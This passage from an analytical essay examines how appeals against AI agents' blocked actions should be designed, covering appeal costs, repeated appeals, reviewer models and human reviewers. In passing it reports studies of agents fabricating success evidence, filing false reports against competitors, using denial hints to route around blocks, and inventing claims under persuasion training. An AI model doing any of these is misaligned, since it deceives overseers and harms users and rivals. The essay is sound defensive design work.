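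The argument works if an appeal is worth its cost to people with good cases and not to people with bad ones, a condition set out in Shavell's *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996). Let V be what a win is worth to the appellant, and let r and f again be the chances that the reviewer reverses a wrongful and a rightful block. Only those with good cases appeal if

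fV < cost of appealing < rV.

Suppose a successful appeal is worth $100, and the chance of success is r = 0.9 for a wrongful block and f = 0.1 for a justified one. Appealing then brings $90 on average to someone with a good case and $10 to someone with a bad one. If an appeal takes $30 worth of effort, only people with good cases will file one. Out of 1,000 blocks, 100 of them wrongful, the reviewer receives 100 appeals, reverses 90 blocks and makes no mistaken reversals.

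Now suppose an agent can appeal for one cent. Even a weak appeal is worth $10, so the agent appeals all 1,000 blocks. The reviewer correctly reverses the same 90, but also reverses 90 of the 900 rightful blocks. The reviewer is as accurate as before, but half of its reversals are now mistakes and it has ten times as many appeals to decide.

Some agents may appeal only when they believe a block is wrong, which would avoid this problem, but an operator can't count on that. Even human courts don't achieve the separation the model describes. About three-quarters of appeals in the United States fail, according to *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010). Shavell says one reason for excessive appeals is that appellants don't pay the court's costs or the other side's.

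When appeals cost too little to deter people with bad cases, Shavell's remedy is to charge a fee. In this example the fee could be anything between $10 and $90, and the principal would have to pay it. A single fee works only if the stakes differ by less than a factor of nine, because it has to be more than 10% of what winning is worth to the person with a bad case who values it most, and less than 90% of what winning is worth to the person with a good case who values it least. The stakes for agents can vary more than that, since a block can lose anything from two minutes to a night's work.

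Schwartz (1995) argued in *A Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* that if only people with good cases appeal, a judge who realises this will rule for everyone who appeals, and then people with bad cases will appeal too. Shavell had suggested procedural rules forbidding judges to draw this inference, but Schwartz doubted that a rational judge would comply. The problem is easier to solve with software, because the operator can send a disputed block to the reviewer without revealing that anyone appealed.

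### Appealing until the answer changes

If an appeal costs only a cent, an agent that loses can keep appealing. If the reviewer wrongly reverses 10% of justified blocks, an agent that appeals one five times has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of winning at least once, assuming the reviews are independent.

Repeated appeals raise the chance of reversal much less for wrongful blocks than for rightful ones, because the reviewer already reverses 90% of wrongful blocks on the first try. The earlier condition for offering appeals was H/B < (1 − p)r / (pf), where p is the share of blocks that are rightful, r and f are the chances that a wrongful and a rightful block are reversed, H is the harm of a mistaken reversal, and B is the benefit of a correct one. Five tries raise r from 0.9 to nearly 1 and f from 0.1 to 0.41. With p at 17%, the highest acceptable H/B falls from about 43 to about 12.

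| Appeals allowed per block | Rightful blocks reversed | Wrongful blocks reversed | Highest acceptable H/B for all the appeals together | Highest acceptable H/B for the last appeal alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 19% | 99% | 25 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 27% | 99.9% | 18 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 41% | Nearly 100% | 12 | Less than 0.01 |

The last column matters most to a designer. After one failed appeal, about two-thirds of the remaining blocks are correct, and each further appeal is nine times harder to justify than the one before. A second appeal is worth offering only if a mistaken reversal does less than five times as much harm as a correct one does good. This is a reason to allow only one appeal for most actions.

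Repeated appeals to the same model aren't fully independent, because the same weights and instructions produce every answer. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the pairs. For the other ten, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 was steadier in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). It judged 774 agent runs eight times each and gave the same verdict all eight times for 91.1% of them.

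Repeated appeals gain less when the reviewer is inconsistent only in a few close cases. Suppose it always reverses 5% of rightful blocks, never reverses 85%, and has a 50% chance of reversing each of the other 10% on every try. An agent appealing a rightful block still has a 10% chance of reversal on a single try, but only about a 15% chance within five tries. If the reviewer always reverses 85% of wrongful blocks, never reverses 5%, and has the same 50% chance on the other 10%, the highest acceptable H/B is about 31 instead of 12.

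For identical appeals, the true figure is probably closer to 15% than to 41%. An agent that rewords each appeal may succeed more often, and if it also learns from each refusal, its chances could even exceed those for independent tries. Pressure can also make a reviewer's verdicts less accurate. *Jagged Judges* (2026) tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks by asking them again, challenging them or pressing them repeatedly. The models changed right verdicts to wrong ones far more often than the reverse.

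If a different model judges a second appeal, its decision is only partly independent of the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of ten open-weight judge models overlapped so much that their votes carried only as much information as those of about 3.5 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

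### False reports against competitors

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested what agents do when a successful complaint benefits the agent that files it. They built three simulations, in which agents marketed products on a social network, competed as chatbots for users' votes, or fished a shared lake. They repeated every set-up eight times, for up to 15 rounds each time. Agents could report one another for breaking the rules, and in the simplest version a single report removed the accused agent from the game.

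Half of the agents in each simulation were bad actors. Some had received extra training on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. Others were prompted to win at all costs and, in the most extreme version, explicitly to abuse the reports.

With the specially trained agents, the reporting system failed in two of the three simulations, marketing and chatbot. Honest agents in those two were removed nearly as fast as rule-breakers, because the rule-breakers filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Nobody had taught them to do this. One reasoned that "it's always good to eliminate competition". The abuse seems to have depended on incentives. In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports, presumably because removing an agent that overfished left more fish for everyone else.

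Gomez's coding agents, which gained nothing by reporting, almost always reported real defects. The contrast with Ye and Steinhardt's study suggests that incentives matter, but they are not the only difference. Ye and Steinhardt deliberately created bad actors, and their good agents mostly used reports honestly. Appeals fall somewhere between the two studies' settings, because an agent benefits from winning but doesn't have to accuse anyone.

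Ye and Steinhardt then compared five ways of handling reports. The table gives their results for the specially trained bad actors. The score measures how well removals separated rule-breakers from honest agents, and a score of 1 is no better than chance.

| What happens to a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishery |
|---|---|---|---|
| It removes the accused at once | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| A small model checks it first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
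| As above, and a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reporters gain or lose standing by equal steps | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reporters lose more standing with each rejected report | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Checking reports helped in all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad actor. Removing anyone whose report failed the check was the best rule against agents with explicit instructions to abuse reports, but it did worse than chance in the chatbot simulation above. Honest agents sometimes make mistakes, and the checker, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, made them too. Escalating loss of standing came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of abuse to expect.

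### Invented evidence and reused reasons

An agent can also invent facts to support its case. No study measures how often this happens in appeals, but agents do it in similar situations. *Failure as a Process* (2026) found that coding agents claimed success with fake evidence in 26% of their failed runs, and that 84% of these fabrications began at or after the step where the run could no longer succeed. A block can similarly leave an agent with no way to complete its task.

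Refusals can prompt fabrication too. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a research agent called Search-R1 almost never gave up when its search tool refused to answer. It searched more, and in 72% of the resulting wrong answers, its reasoning mentioned a finding it had never seen. The agent may not have been lying, but a reviewer that relied on its account would still have been misled.

An agent can also misuse the reasons it receives for a block, for instance by describing the same fourteen deletions as something else. *From Denial to Detour* (2026) examines how hints in a denial can lead agents to use another tool to get around the block. The reviewer should therefore compare the effects of a new request with those of the action the classifier blocked, and give little weight to the agent's wording.

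### Limits on repetition

An operator can store the outcome of each appeal, as Mails.ai does, so that the agent gains nothing by asking again. The record should identify the effect of the action, in this case the fourteen branches and their latest commits, so that a reworded appeal doesn't count as a new one. *From Denial to Detour* describes a security system called ClawSentry that similarly records the capabilities and targets it has denied during a session and treats a rephrased attempt as a repeat.

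Storing outcomes makes the reviewer's mistakes permanent for an honest appellant. If 830 of 1,000 blocks are wrongful, a reviewer with an r of 0.9 would leave 83 of them in force for good. The operator can correct many of these mistakes by reopening a case when the appellant supplies a new fact that the reviewer can check, such as the hosting service's record that the team squashed and merged a branch.

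A cap on appeals has to apply to the principal, because anyone can start another agent in seconds. Caps hurt honest users most when a faulty classifier rule blocks many legitimate actions at once. A user with fifty actions blocked in one morning would quickly use up a limit of ten appeals, just when those appeals could reveal the fault. A limit on lost appeals is fairer. If good appeals succeed 90% of the time (r = 0.9) and bad ones 10% (f = 0.1), a principal with only good cases could file about 100 appeals before losing ten, while one with only bad cases could file about 11. The principal with bad cases would still win about once, and could start again under a new account unless the operator checks identities.

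Circuit breakers, like those in Claude Code and Codex, limit denials whether or not anyone appeals. In the design tested in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), an agent gets a fixed number of retries. After that, the system blocks the call permanently and sends a person the full history, including all the feedback the agent received. Sending the case to a person protects honest users. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) describes three public incidents in which coding software blocked an action that the user had clearly authorised and offered no way forward. These incidents show that a hard stop can affect users who did nothing wrong, but three are too few to estimate how often that happens.

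The operator also has to decide whether a lost appeal counts as another denial. If it does, an agent that honestly appeals its first block and loses would reach a limit of three denials at its second block. Counting each block once, whatever happens on appeal, avoids penalising the agent for appealing.

### Making bad appeals costly

Schwartz pointed out that a court can't set a higher upfront fee for people with bad cases, because it can't yet tell who they are. A deposit avoids this problem by charging them afterwards, since the principal puts down a sum D and loses it only if the appeal fails. Suppose winning is worth V, good appeals succeed with probability r = 0.9, and bad ones succeed with probability f = 0.1. A good appeal is then worth 0.9V − 0.1D on average, and a bad one 0.1V − 0.9D. The deposit deters bad appeals if D is more than V/9, and good appeals are still worth bringing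 if D is less than 9V.

A single deposit can therefore work even if the stakes differ by a factor of up to 81, compared with nine for a flat fee. For a $100 case, any deposit between about $11 and $900 would work.

If filing an appeal requires a $100 deposit, which is lost when the appeal is rejected, someone with a good case still loses the money one time in ten, and a freelancer may not be able to tie it up. Deposits also do little to stop a well-funded attacker, for whom a mistaken reversal may be worth far more than $100. If the company that decides the appeals also keeps the deposits, it earns money by rejecting appeals, so the deposits should go to someone else.

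Loss of standing uses the appellant's record instead of money. In Ye and Steinhardt's escalating version, a reporter's standing is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + penalty),

where v is the number of reports that the checker confirmed. The first rejected report adds 3 to the penalty, the second 6, the third 9, and so on. A new reporter starts at two-thirds. After one rejected report, it takes six confirmed ones to get back to that level, and after two it takes 18. The rule makes it hard to hide false reports among true ones. A reporter who files 300 reports and wants to stay at or above the starting level can include at most nine false ones. If each rejected report added only 1 to the penalty, it could include 100.

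Applied to appeals, the same rule would punish honest appellants for the reviewer's mistakes. A principal who contests only wrongful blocks but loses one appeal in ten to reviewer error would drop below their starting standing at the third loss, around the thirtieth appeal. Ye and Steinhardt prove that under this rule standing eventually falls to zero for anyone with a steady share of rejected reports, however small. With a constant penalty of 3 per loss, the honest principal's standing would settle at 0.75, safely above the starting level.

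An operator who adopts the escalating rule should therefore let old losses expire, or count only appeals that contained a false statement. The operator should attach the record to the principal, because a new copy of an agent would otherwise start with a clean one. If a principal has a poor record, the operator should slow its appeals or require more evidence before closing the channel, because the principal can still be wrongly blocked.

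### Evidence the reviewer can check

Many of these problems shrink if the reviewer bases decisions on records and ignores arguments. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) tested a strict version of this idea. One model proposed one of seven options, and the choice had to meet a fixed requirement. A second model reviewed the proposal. In one setup, any readable recommendation from the reviewer took effect. In the other, it took effect only if the reviewer produced a record, which a program checked, showing that the proposal broke the requirement and the replacement met it.

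Ali used two small open models as reviewers. In 96 tasks where the proposal was already the best one, each unrestricted reviewer replaced it with a worse option 85 times. The evidence rule prevented all of these errors and kept almost all of the repairs to proposals that broke the requirement. Telling the reviewers they could leave a proposal alone was much less reliable. It stopped one model from replacing any of 48 correct proposals, but the other replaced all 48.

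The evidence rule led to worse results when a proposal met the requirement but wasn't the best choice. In a second set of tasks, about choosing public projects, reviewers under the rule could not improve such proposals, and the share that ended in the best choice was 51 percentage points lower with one model and 87.5 points lower with the other. An honest appellant faces the same difficulty when the decisive fact isn't on record. If the developer told a colleague over lunch that the fourteen branches could be deleted, the reviewer can't confirm it and the block stands. A person should hear some of those cases.

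Preventing abuse also depends on who keeps the records. In one simulation in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a dishonest organisation hosted everyone's records, and all 55 false reports against agents of the two honest organisations succeeded. When the system checked the honest organisations' own records instead, the same 55 reports all failed. Likewise, a log that the agent can edit is no better evidence than the agent's word.

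### Giving reasons without giving away the threshold

A refusal can cite the rule the classifier applied and leave out the number or wording that would have passed. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) lists denial codes of this type, which name the kind of mismatch, such as the wrong operation or too large an amount. For the branches, the code might read "bulk deletion of shared branches" without revealing that the limit is ten.

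An honest agent then has to guess how much to change and may waste a few attempts, but it would be worse off with no reason at all. In the experiment by Sankar and colleagues, adding an explanation to each refusal cut blocked calls from 983 to 719.

Incomplete reasons can be nearly as unhelpful as none. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family refused public housing for having too many assets. The family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, but is refused because it also owns a home. When several reasons applied, fixing one of them left the request denied at least 96% of the time in six of the study's seven rule systems. This figure weights every possible combination of circumstances equally, so it isn't a rate for real applicants. Of 17,859 explanations by language models that stated one true reason in full, 37% would have left the person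 denied.

A refusal should list every rule that the action broke. This reveals no thresholds, and it keeps an honest agent from using its only appeal on one violation without knowing about another.

### Training agents on appeals they win

All of these defences are designed for agents that don't change, but developers keep training agents, and rewarding them for finishing tasks will also reinforce whatever wins appeals. Nobody appears to have trained agents on appeals against blocks, so the best evidence comes from training models to persuade in other settings.

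In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to argue for the prosecution in criminal cases from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, and the reward depended almost entirely on how far the prosecutor moved another model, playing a juror, towards conviction. Over 100 training steps against an initially sceptical juror, the average shift in the juror's estimated probability of conviction rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the other. The number of invented claims per case rose from about one to more than six.

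In one case, about a man killed in 1804 during a ghost scare in Hammersmith, a prosecutor model claimed that nobody had reported a phantom that night, although nothing in the evidence supported this. Training also made the models worse at recognising when they had made something up, particularly in the middle of an argument. An agent trained this way might make a false statement in an appeal and sincerely believe it.

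The habit spread to tasks outside the training, such as persuading someone to view a house. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) reports that a trained persuader could still persuade models it had not encountered in training. Replacing the reviewer may therefore not protect an operator for long.

Wei and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect faded during training, even though the models' reasoning showed that they could identify the tactics.
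- Training the models to spot invented claims made them almost perfect at spotting them and barely changed how they argued.
- Penalising forbidden tactics in the reward cut their use by about 55%, but the models became much less persuasive than under the original reward. Deceptive tactics proved harder to reduce than coercive ones.

The exact counts are uncertain because the models were small and the same model both played the juror and identified the inventions. The juror also based its judgments on what it was told. An agent would gain much less by inventing a merge if the reviewer checked the repository, but nobody has tested whether that would keep the habit from forming.

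The loss of persuasiveness, a drawback for Wei and colleagues, would hardly matter here, because an operator has no use for agents that are good at winning appeals they should lose. A developer could also remove the incentive to win such appeals. In training, a program can check whether each block was wrongful, so the reward can depend on whether the agent was right to appeal and told the truth, regardless of whether it won. Training on real appeals is riskier because the developer often has only the reviewer's decision to go by, so an agent that fooled the reviewer would get the full reward.

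## Choosing who decides

A reviewer's mistakes can mislead training, and they also decide which principals get their blocks reversed. There are five realistic candidates for the job, and none is best on every count:

| Reviewer | Accuracy | Speed | Cost | Independence | Knowledge of the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same classifier with more time | Corrects hasty mistakes, repeats those caused by missing facts | Seconds | A cent or so | None | The same record as before |
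| A different model | Good when it can check facts | Seconds to minutes | Cents | Partial, since models share errors | Whatever the operator gives it |
| The principal | Poor on routine prompts, unknown on appeals | Seconds at the keyboard, otherwise hours | A few minutes of attention | Low, since the principal wants the task done | Best on what the task was for, often weak on what a command does |
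| The provider's staff | Probably good with training and tools | Hours to weeks | Dollars | Low, unless separate from the classifier's makers | Good on the policy, weak on the customer's project |
| An outside body | Limited by the records it receives | Weeks to months | Highest | Best | Weakest |

The accuracy column is the least certain because hardly anyone has measured how well these reviewers decide appeals. The largest relevant experiment compared people with a classifier on a simpler task.

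### People and a classifier on the same commands

Anthropic recruited the 1,053 testers mentioned earlier through a research vendor, for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They answered permission prompts while working in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Auto mode then judged the same commands.

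| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands that should have been stopped, while auto mode's classifier stopped 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

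Anthropic tested its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a disaster and little sense of what was normal for the project. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the testers' harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

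Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker, because a model did the grading and people who choose manual approval may do different work. The 89% figure is plausible for a current model, since Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that Auto-review denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached.

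### From a stream of prompts to a single appeal

If developers decided appeals the way these testers answered prompts, they would approve 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier had blocked, so f, the chance of reversing a rightful block, would be about 0.85. Suppose they also approved 97% of harmless commands, the rate at which Claude Code users approve prompts in general. With 17% of blocks rightful, the highest acceptable H/B would fall from 43 to about 5.5, compared with 4.8 if developers reversed every block without reading it.

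That is too pessimistic, because appeals are rare and marked as disputed, whereas the testers encountered one bad command among many routine ones. But rarity alone probably wouldn't help much, because the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, before they had tired.

What people have to read may matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, but only 3% of its permission requests. Plans come up less often and describe in ordinary language what the agent intends to do. An appeal could look much more like a plan than like a shell command. However, the 39% doesn't measure how well people spot danger, since many of those users may have just wanted a different plan.

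*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing the effect of fewer prompts. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided on all 18. Another saw only the ten that a model had passed on, including all seven oversteps. Filtering out most of the routine prompts didn't make people stricter. The group that saw every action blocked 59.6% of the oversteps and the group that saw ten blocked 53.9%, a difference small enough to be chance in groups of 34 and 44 people.

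Yan's participants still did far better than 13.6%, perhaps because the prompts described each action in plain language, though the tasks were also very different. To some extent, they approved high-stakes actions less often. In the group that saw ten prompts, 84% let the assistant phone the airport, but only 30% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals weren't mistakes, because people may let an assistant do more than they first asked.

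People in the two experiments were not told that a classifier had refused the action. Knowing about the block could make them more cautious, but hearing that their agent believes the block is wrong could make them more likely to approve.

The content of the request is easier to get right. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approval prompts show commands but not their effects on files. A prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends showing an action's consequences and whether it can be undone.

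Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, argue that human review should come after a denial, when a person can see the relevant facts and choose to approve the action once, narrow it or confirm the denial. For the fourteen branches, the screen might show that the team has merged eleven, that three hold a colleague's unfinished work, and that no backup exists. The developer would probably limit the deletion to the eleven merged branches, which a yes-or-no prompt doesn't allow. This is a design argument rather than an experimental result, but it fits the evidence better than another "Allow?" button. It also helps explain Anthropic's advice that users should still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, since a developer can give one such change more attention than they would give each of fifty prompts.

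### Models that decide disputes

The most direct evidence on models comes from sellers blocked by a large e-commerce platform. When a first employee rejects a seller's appeal, a second employee may look again. Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, built a system to predict the second employee's decision. (Two of the three work at Amazon.)

A model that read only the case file agreed with the employee 70.8% of the time. Letting it answer that it needed more information raised agreement to 87.5%. Adding a structured record of the checks employees had made in similar cases raised it to 95.8%, but pasting in old cases as plain text lowered it to 63.0%. The test set was tiny, and the three higher figures would fit agreement in 17, 21 and 23 of 24 cases.

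The live results are more convincing. Over four weeks in early 2026, the full system agreed with the second employee in 132 of 136 cases. It chose to reinstate 47 of the 48 sellers whom the employee reinstated and none of the 87 whom the employee kept blocked. If the employees were always right, r, the chance of reversing a wrongful block, is about 0.98, and f is probably below 4%. In three of the four disagreements, the model asked for more information where the employee had reached a decision.

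Du and colleagues attribute most reversals to extra checking rather than better reasoning. The second employee had often looked up a supplier or validated an invoice when the first had not, and overturned cases involved 144% more checks on average. This weakens the case for giving the same classifier more time once it has made a careful check. A different model may not do much better either without new facts.

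Results from sellers' appeals probably overstate how well a model judges appeals, because sellers' claims can be checked against invoices and registries. In longer interactions, important mistakes can depend on something that happened many steps earlier. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that model judges missed many defects that human reviewers caught in agents carrying out real transactions.

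How the operator puts the question also affects the answer. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025), models answered multiple-choice questions and were then given a wrong answer with reasons for it. GPT-4.1 abandoned 23.5% of its correct answers when the challenge came as a follow-up message, and 13.4% when it compared the two answers side by side. A message that stated only what the answer "should be", without reasons, made the eight models abandon three-quarters of their correct answers on average. Newer models may be less easily swayed, but an appeal should still open a new session that presents the block and the objection side by side, and should never be a reply in the classifier's own conversation.

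A new session matters even more if the reviewer is the same model as the agent. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found that models rated an action as safer when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented it in a fresh context. In one code-review test, this made models five times as likely to approve a patch containing a planted vulnerability. Telling the model that it had written the patch did not by itself cause the bias, and more reasoning did not reliably remove it.

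### Conflicts of interest

A provider that hears appeals against its own classifier is judging its own work. A wrongful block mostly hurts the customer, while a mistaken reversal can bring the provider bad publicity, so its staff have some reason to uphold doubtful blocks. They also have a reason to favor appeals from customers who pay a lot.

Outsiders can detect some of this from the provider's own numbers. Suppose a provider claims that 99% of its million blocks were rightful, which implies about 10,000 wrongful ones. If it then reverses 12,000 on appeal, either the claim is false or many of the reversals were mistaken, however few people appealed. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) develops this test and notes that it fails when the classifier, the second reviewers and the auditors all misapply the policy in the same way, because reversals stay low and measured accuracy stays high.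 Adding reviewers with the same training wouldn't help, so someone who learned the policy elsewhere has to review a sample of the cases.

The principal's conflict of interest is simpler, because the principal wants the task done. This is harmless when the principal also bears the loss. A developer is entitled to risk their own unfinished branch, but three of the fourteen branches may belong to a colleague who has no say in the appeal. Whether a principal gets to decide should therefore depend on who would be harmed by a wrong decision, as well as on who owns the repository.

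Reviewer models may favor related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers. Each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge in the same family than from the other judges, and differences in quality did not explain the gap. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that most judges gave related models too much credit, and that the bias was most severe on coding tasks.

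The evidence on judging agents is less consistent. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was too lenient on a Claude agent's failures, and GPT-6 Sol was too lenient on GPT-4o's, but GPT-5 mini, another OpenAI model, was harsh on GPT-4o. With only two agents, bias toward a judge's own model family is hard to separate from differences in ability.

An appeal reviewer that favors the agent would be too willing to reverse blocks, and one that shares the classifier's blind spots would uphold wrongful ones. Claude Code and Codex each use an agent and a classifier made by the same company, so a reviewer from that company could have both problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer share more errors, which is a reason to use a reviewer from another company. However, companies that use these agents may not want to send their code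 to a second provider.

Awuni and colleagues found that much of the favoritism was associated with how predictable the text was to the judge. This hints at a cheaper remedy: a reviewer that reads checked facts and none of the agent's prose would have less to favor. It would still make any errors it shares with the classifier.

### A separate appeals unit

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, proposes two levels of review for private companies whose AI systems make consequential decisions. The first is an internal appeals unit that is structurally separate and has its own standards. Above it sits an external ombudsman, tribunal or regulator. Abiri attaches several conditions:

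- The provider cannot choose which cases the reviewers may hear.
- Reviewers have a guaranteed right to the records, including material about the model where a decision depends on it.
- The provider publishes short deadlines, and its silence doesn't count as a refusal.
- Each decision comes with reasons, and a public register lists appeals, outcomes and any changes to the rules.

Abiri warns that without conditions like these, an appeal can be mostly for show and change little. Even prominent oversight bodies have struggled when they depended on the company they oversaw for their authority and data.

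Abiri doesn't specify what separation means inside a company. At a minimum, the unit shouldn't report to the team that builds the classifier, and nobody's bonus should depend on how many blocks are upheld. The unit should be able to restore an account without asking permission. It should also be able to order repairs to the classifier, because otherwise it will keep reversing the same mistake.

A unit to review appeals needn't be enormous. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, they would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 70 people working full time. At an hour each, they would take more than 400 people. A model could first handle the easy reversals and leave the rest to people, although the company would then have to check the model's refusals too.

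The argument for the proposal is about legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a company's power as rightful. Abiri presents no trial of such a unit, and the psychology is less settled than the proposal assumes, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that being able to appeal did not make moderation decisions seem fairer to people. The practical case seems stronger, because closing an account can stop a company's work and the provider that closed it holds nearly all the evidence. For a refused command, two levels of review would be excessive, and the rule about silence would be dangerous because the branches should stay untouched when an appeal goes unanswered.

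### Matching reviewers to restrictions

The best reviewer for an easily undone action is a different model with access to checked facts, because it answers in seconds at any hour and its mistakes do little harm. But whether an action is easily undone is itself a judgement, and the classifier may have blocked the action on that basis. For a branch, a program should confirm that a backup exists before the appeal reaches the model. Small steps can also add up to something harmful even if each is reversible. Surapani and colleagues compared ten kinds of authorisation mechanism and found that none did more than partly limit this cumulative effect.

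The principal should decide matters that it has the authority to permit and whose consequences it would bear if something went wrong. If a company-wide rule caused the block, the company's security team should decide, not the developer. People may still approve requests out of habit, and letting them set rules in advance doesn't reliably prevent this. Participants in Yan's study who could write their own rules chose "ask me" for 81% of them, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps that came back to them. Attackers can also exploit this habit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. The operator's software, not the agent, should therefore write the summaries reviewers see, using facts the software has checked.

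Trained staff should decide appeals over withdrawn capabilities and closed accounts, because these cases depend on identity, intent and past behaviour. Experience seems to matter. *The Gray Area* (2026) examined disputed moderation on Reddit and found that human moderators typically reversed bots' decisions, and experienced moderators corrected inexperienced ones. A later decision by a more senior person isn't necessarily right, though. The more serious objection is that the staff work for the provider, so they should be in a separate unit.

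An outside body is best suited to reviewing account closures that the unit has upheld and patterns across many cases, such as a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate security work. It can find a misreading that a provider's own audit would miss because the auditors share it. The 65-day average at Appeals Centre Europe suggests that an outside body is a poor choice when someone needs a quick answer. A freelancer, for example, might lose clients before getting an account back. A provider could reduce that harm by restoring limited access during the review, unless it suspects a serious attack.

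Providers will also object that outsiders could leak how their detection works, which would help attackers. A small group of vetted reviewers could examine the sensitive cases and publish only the outcome. Making a provider submit to such a body is harder. Most agent providers' services probably fall outside the EU's rules on settling disputes out of court. Until a law requires providers to submit, an outside body would depend on their consent for its cases and records, which is the dependence Abiri warns against.

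## Putting the procedure together and testing it

A company that runs its own coding agents can write the policy, choose the reviewers and keep the records itself, so it doesn't need an outside body's cooperation. But it will find few published designs to copy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agent systems. It found a clear record of the agent's actions in 37 of them, a clear way to repair a bad action in two, and a clear way to challenge an action and get a review in one, which came from general work on contestable AI, not from an agent system.

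Shi and DiFranzo picked documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and companies may have procedures they don't publish. So the counts don't measure how common appeals are, but they suggest that a new design is likely to fail in the links between the record of an action, the challenge to it and the repair. The simplest safeguard is to give every block an identifier and record the appeal, the decision and any later fix under that identifier.

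### Three classes of restriction

The company first has to decide who may appeal what. It can sort its restrictions by asking whether it could undo the action, who would bear the harm in the meantime, and whether the rule leaves room for judgement.

| Class | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Never appealable | Nobody can undo the action, and the rule leaves no room for judgement | Sending source code to a destination that isn't on the company's list; switching off the log of blocks |
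| Appealable only by the principal | Nobody can undo the action but the rule calls for judgement, or other people would bear harm before anyone undid it | Emailing a customer; cancelling a job on a shared cluster that may be a colleague's |
| Open to the agent | The company can undo the action exactly, and only the principal would bear harm in the meantime | Deleting merged branches that have a backup; resetting the developer's own test database from a saved copy |

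The principal here is the developer who set the task. If a fixed rule covers an action that the company can undo, an appeal is still possible, but the reviewer decides only whether the rule applies.

For the first question, the company can use the definition in *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026). An action is exactly reversible if the system has recorded the earlier state in full, the principal can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. The paper treats any unknown tool as irreversible, and the company should do the same.

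The class depends on the facts as well as the command. The agent may appeal a block on deleting the fourteen branches if a program confirms that each has a backup and that the team has merged them all. If three hold a colleague's unfinished work, only the developer may appeal. The program should assign the class rather than the agent, which would have a reason to pick the most lenient one, or the classifier, whose label may be the mistake in dispute.

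People will disagree about these classes. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with the help of AI. Sufi then reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 of the reviewed ratings matched the draft, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. When two ratings differ, the company should use the stricter one until someone has tested whether the action can be undone.

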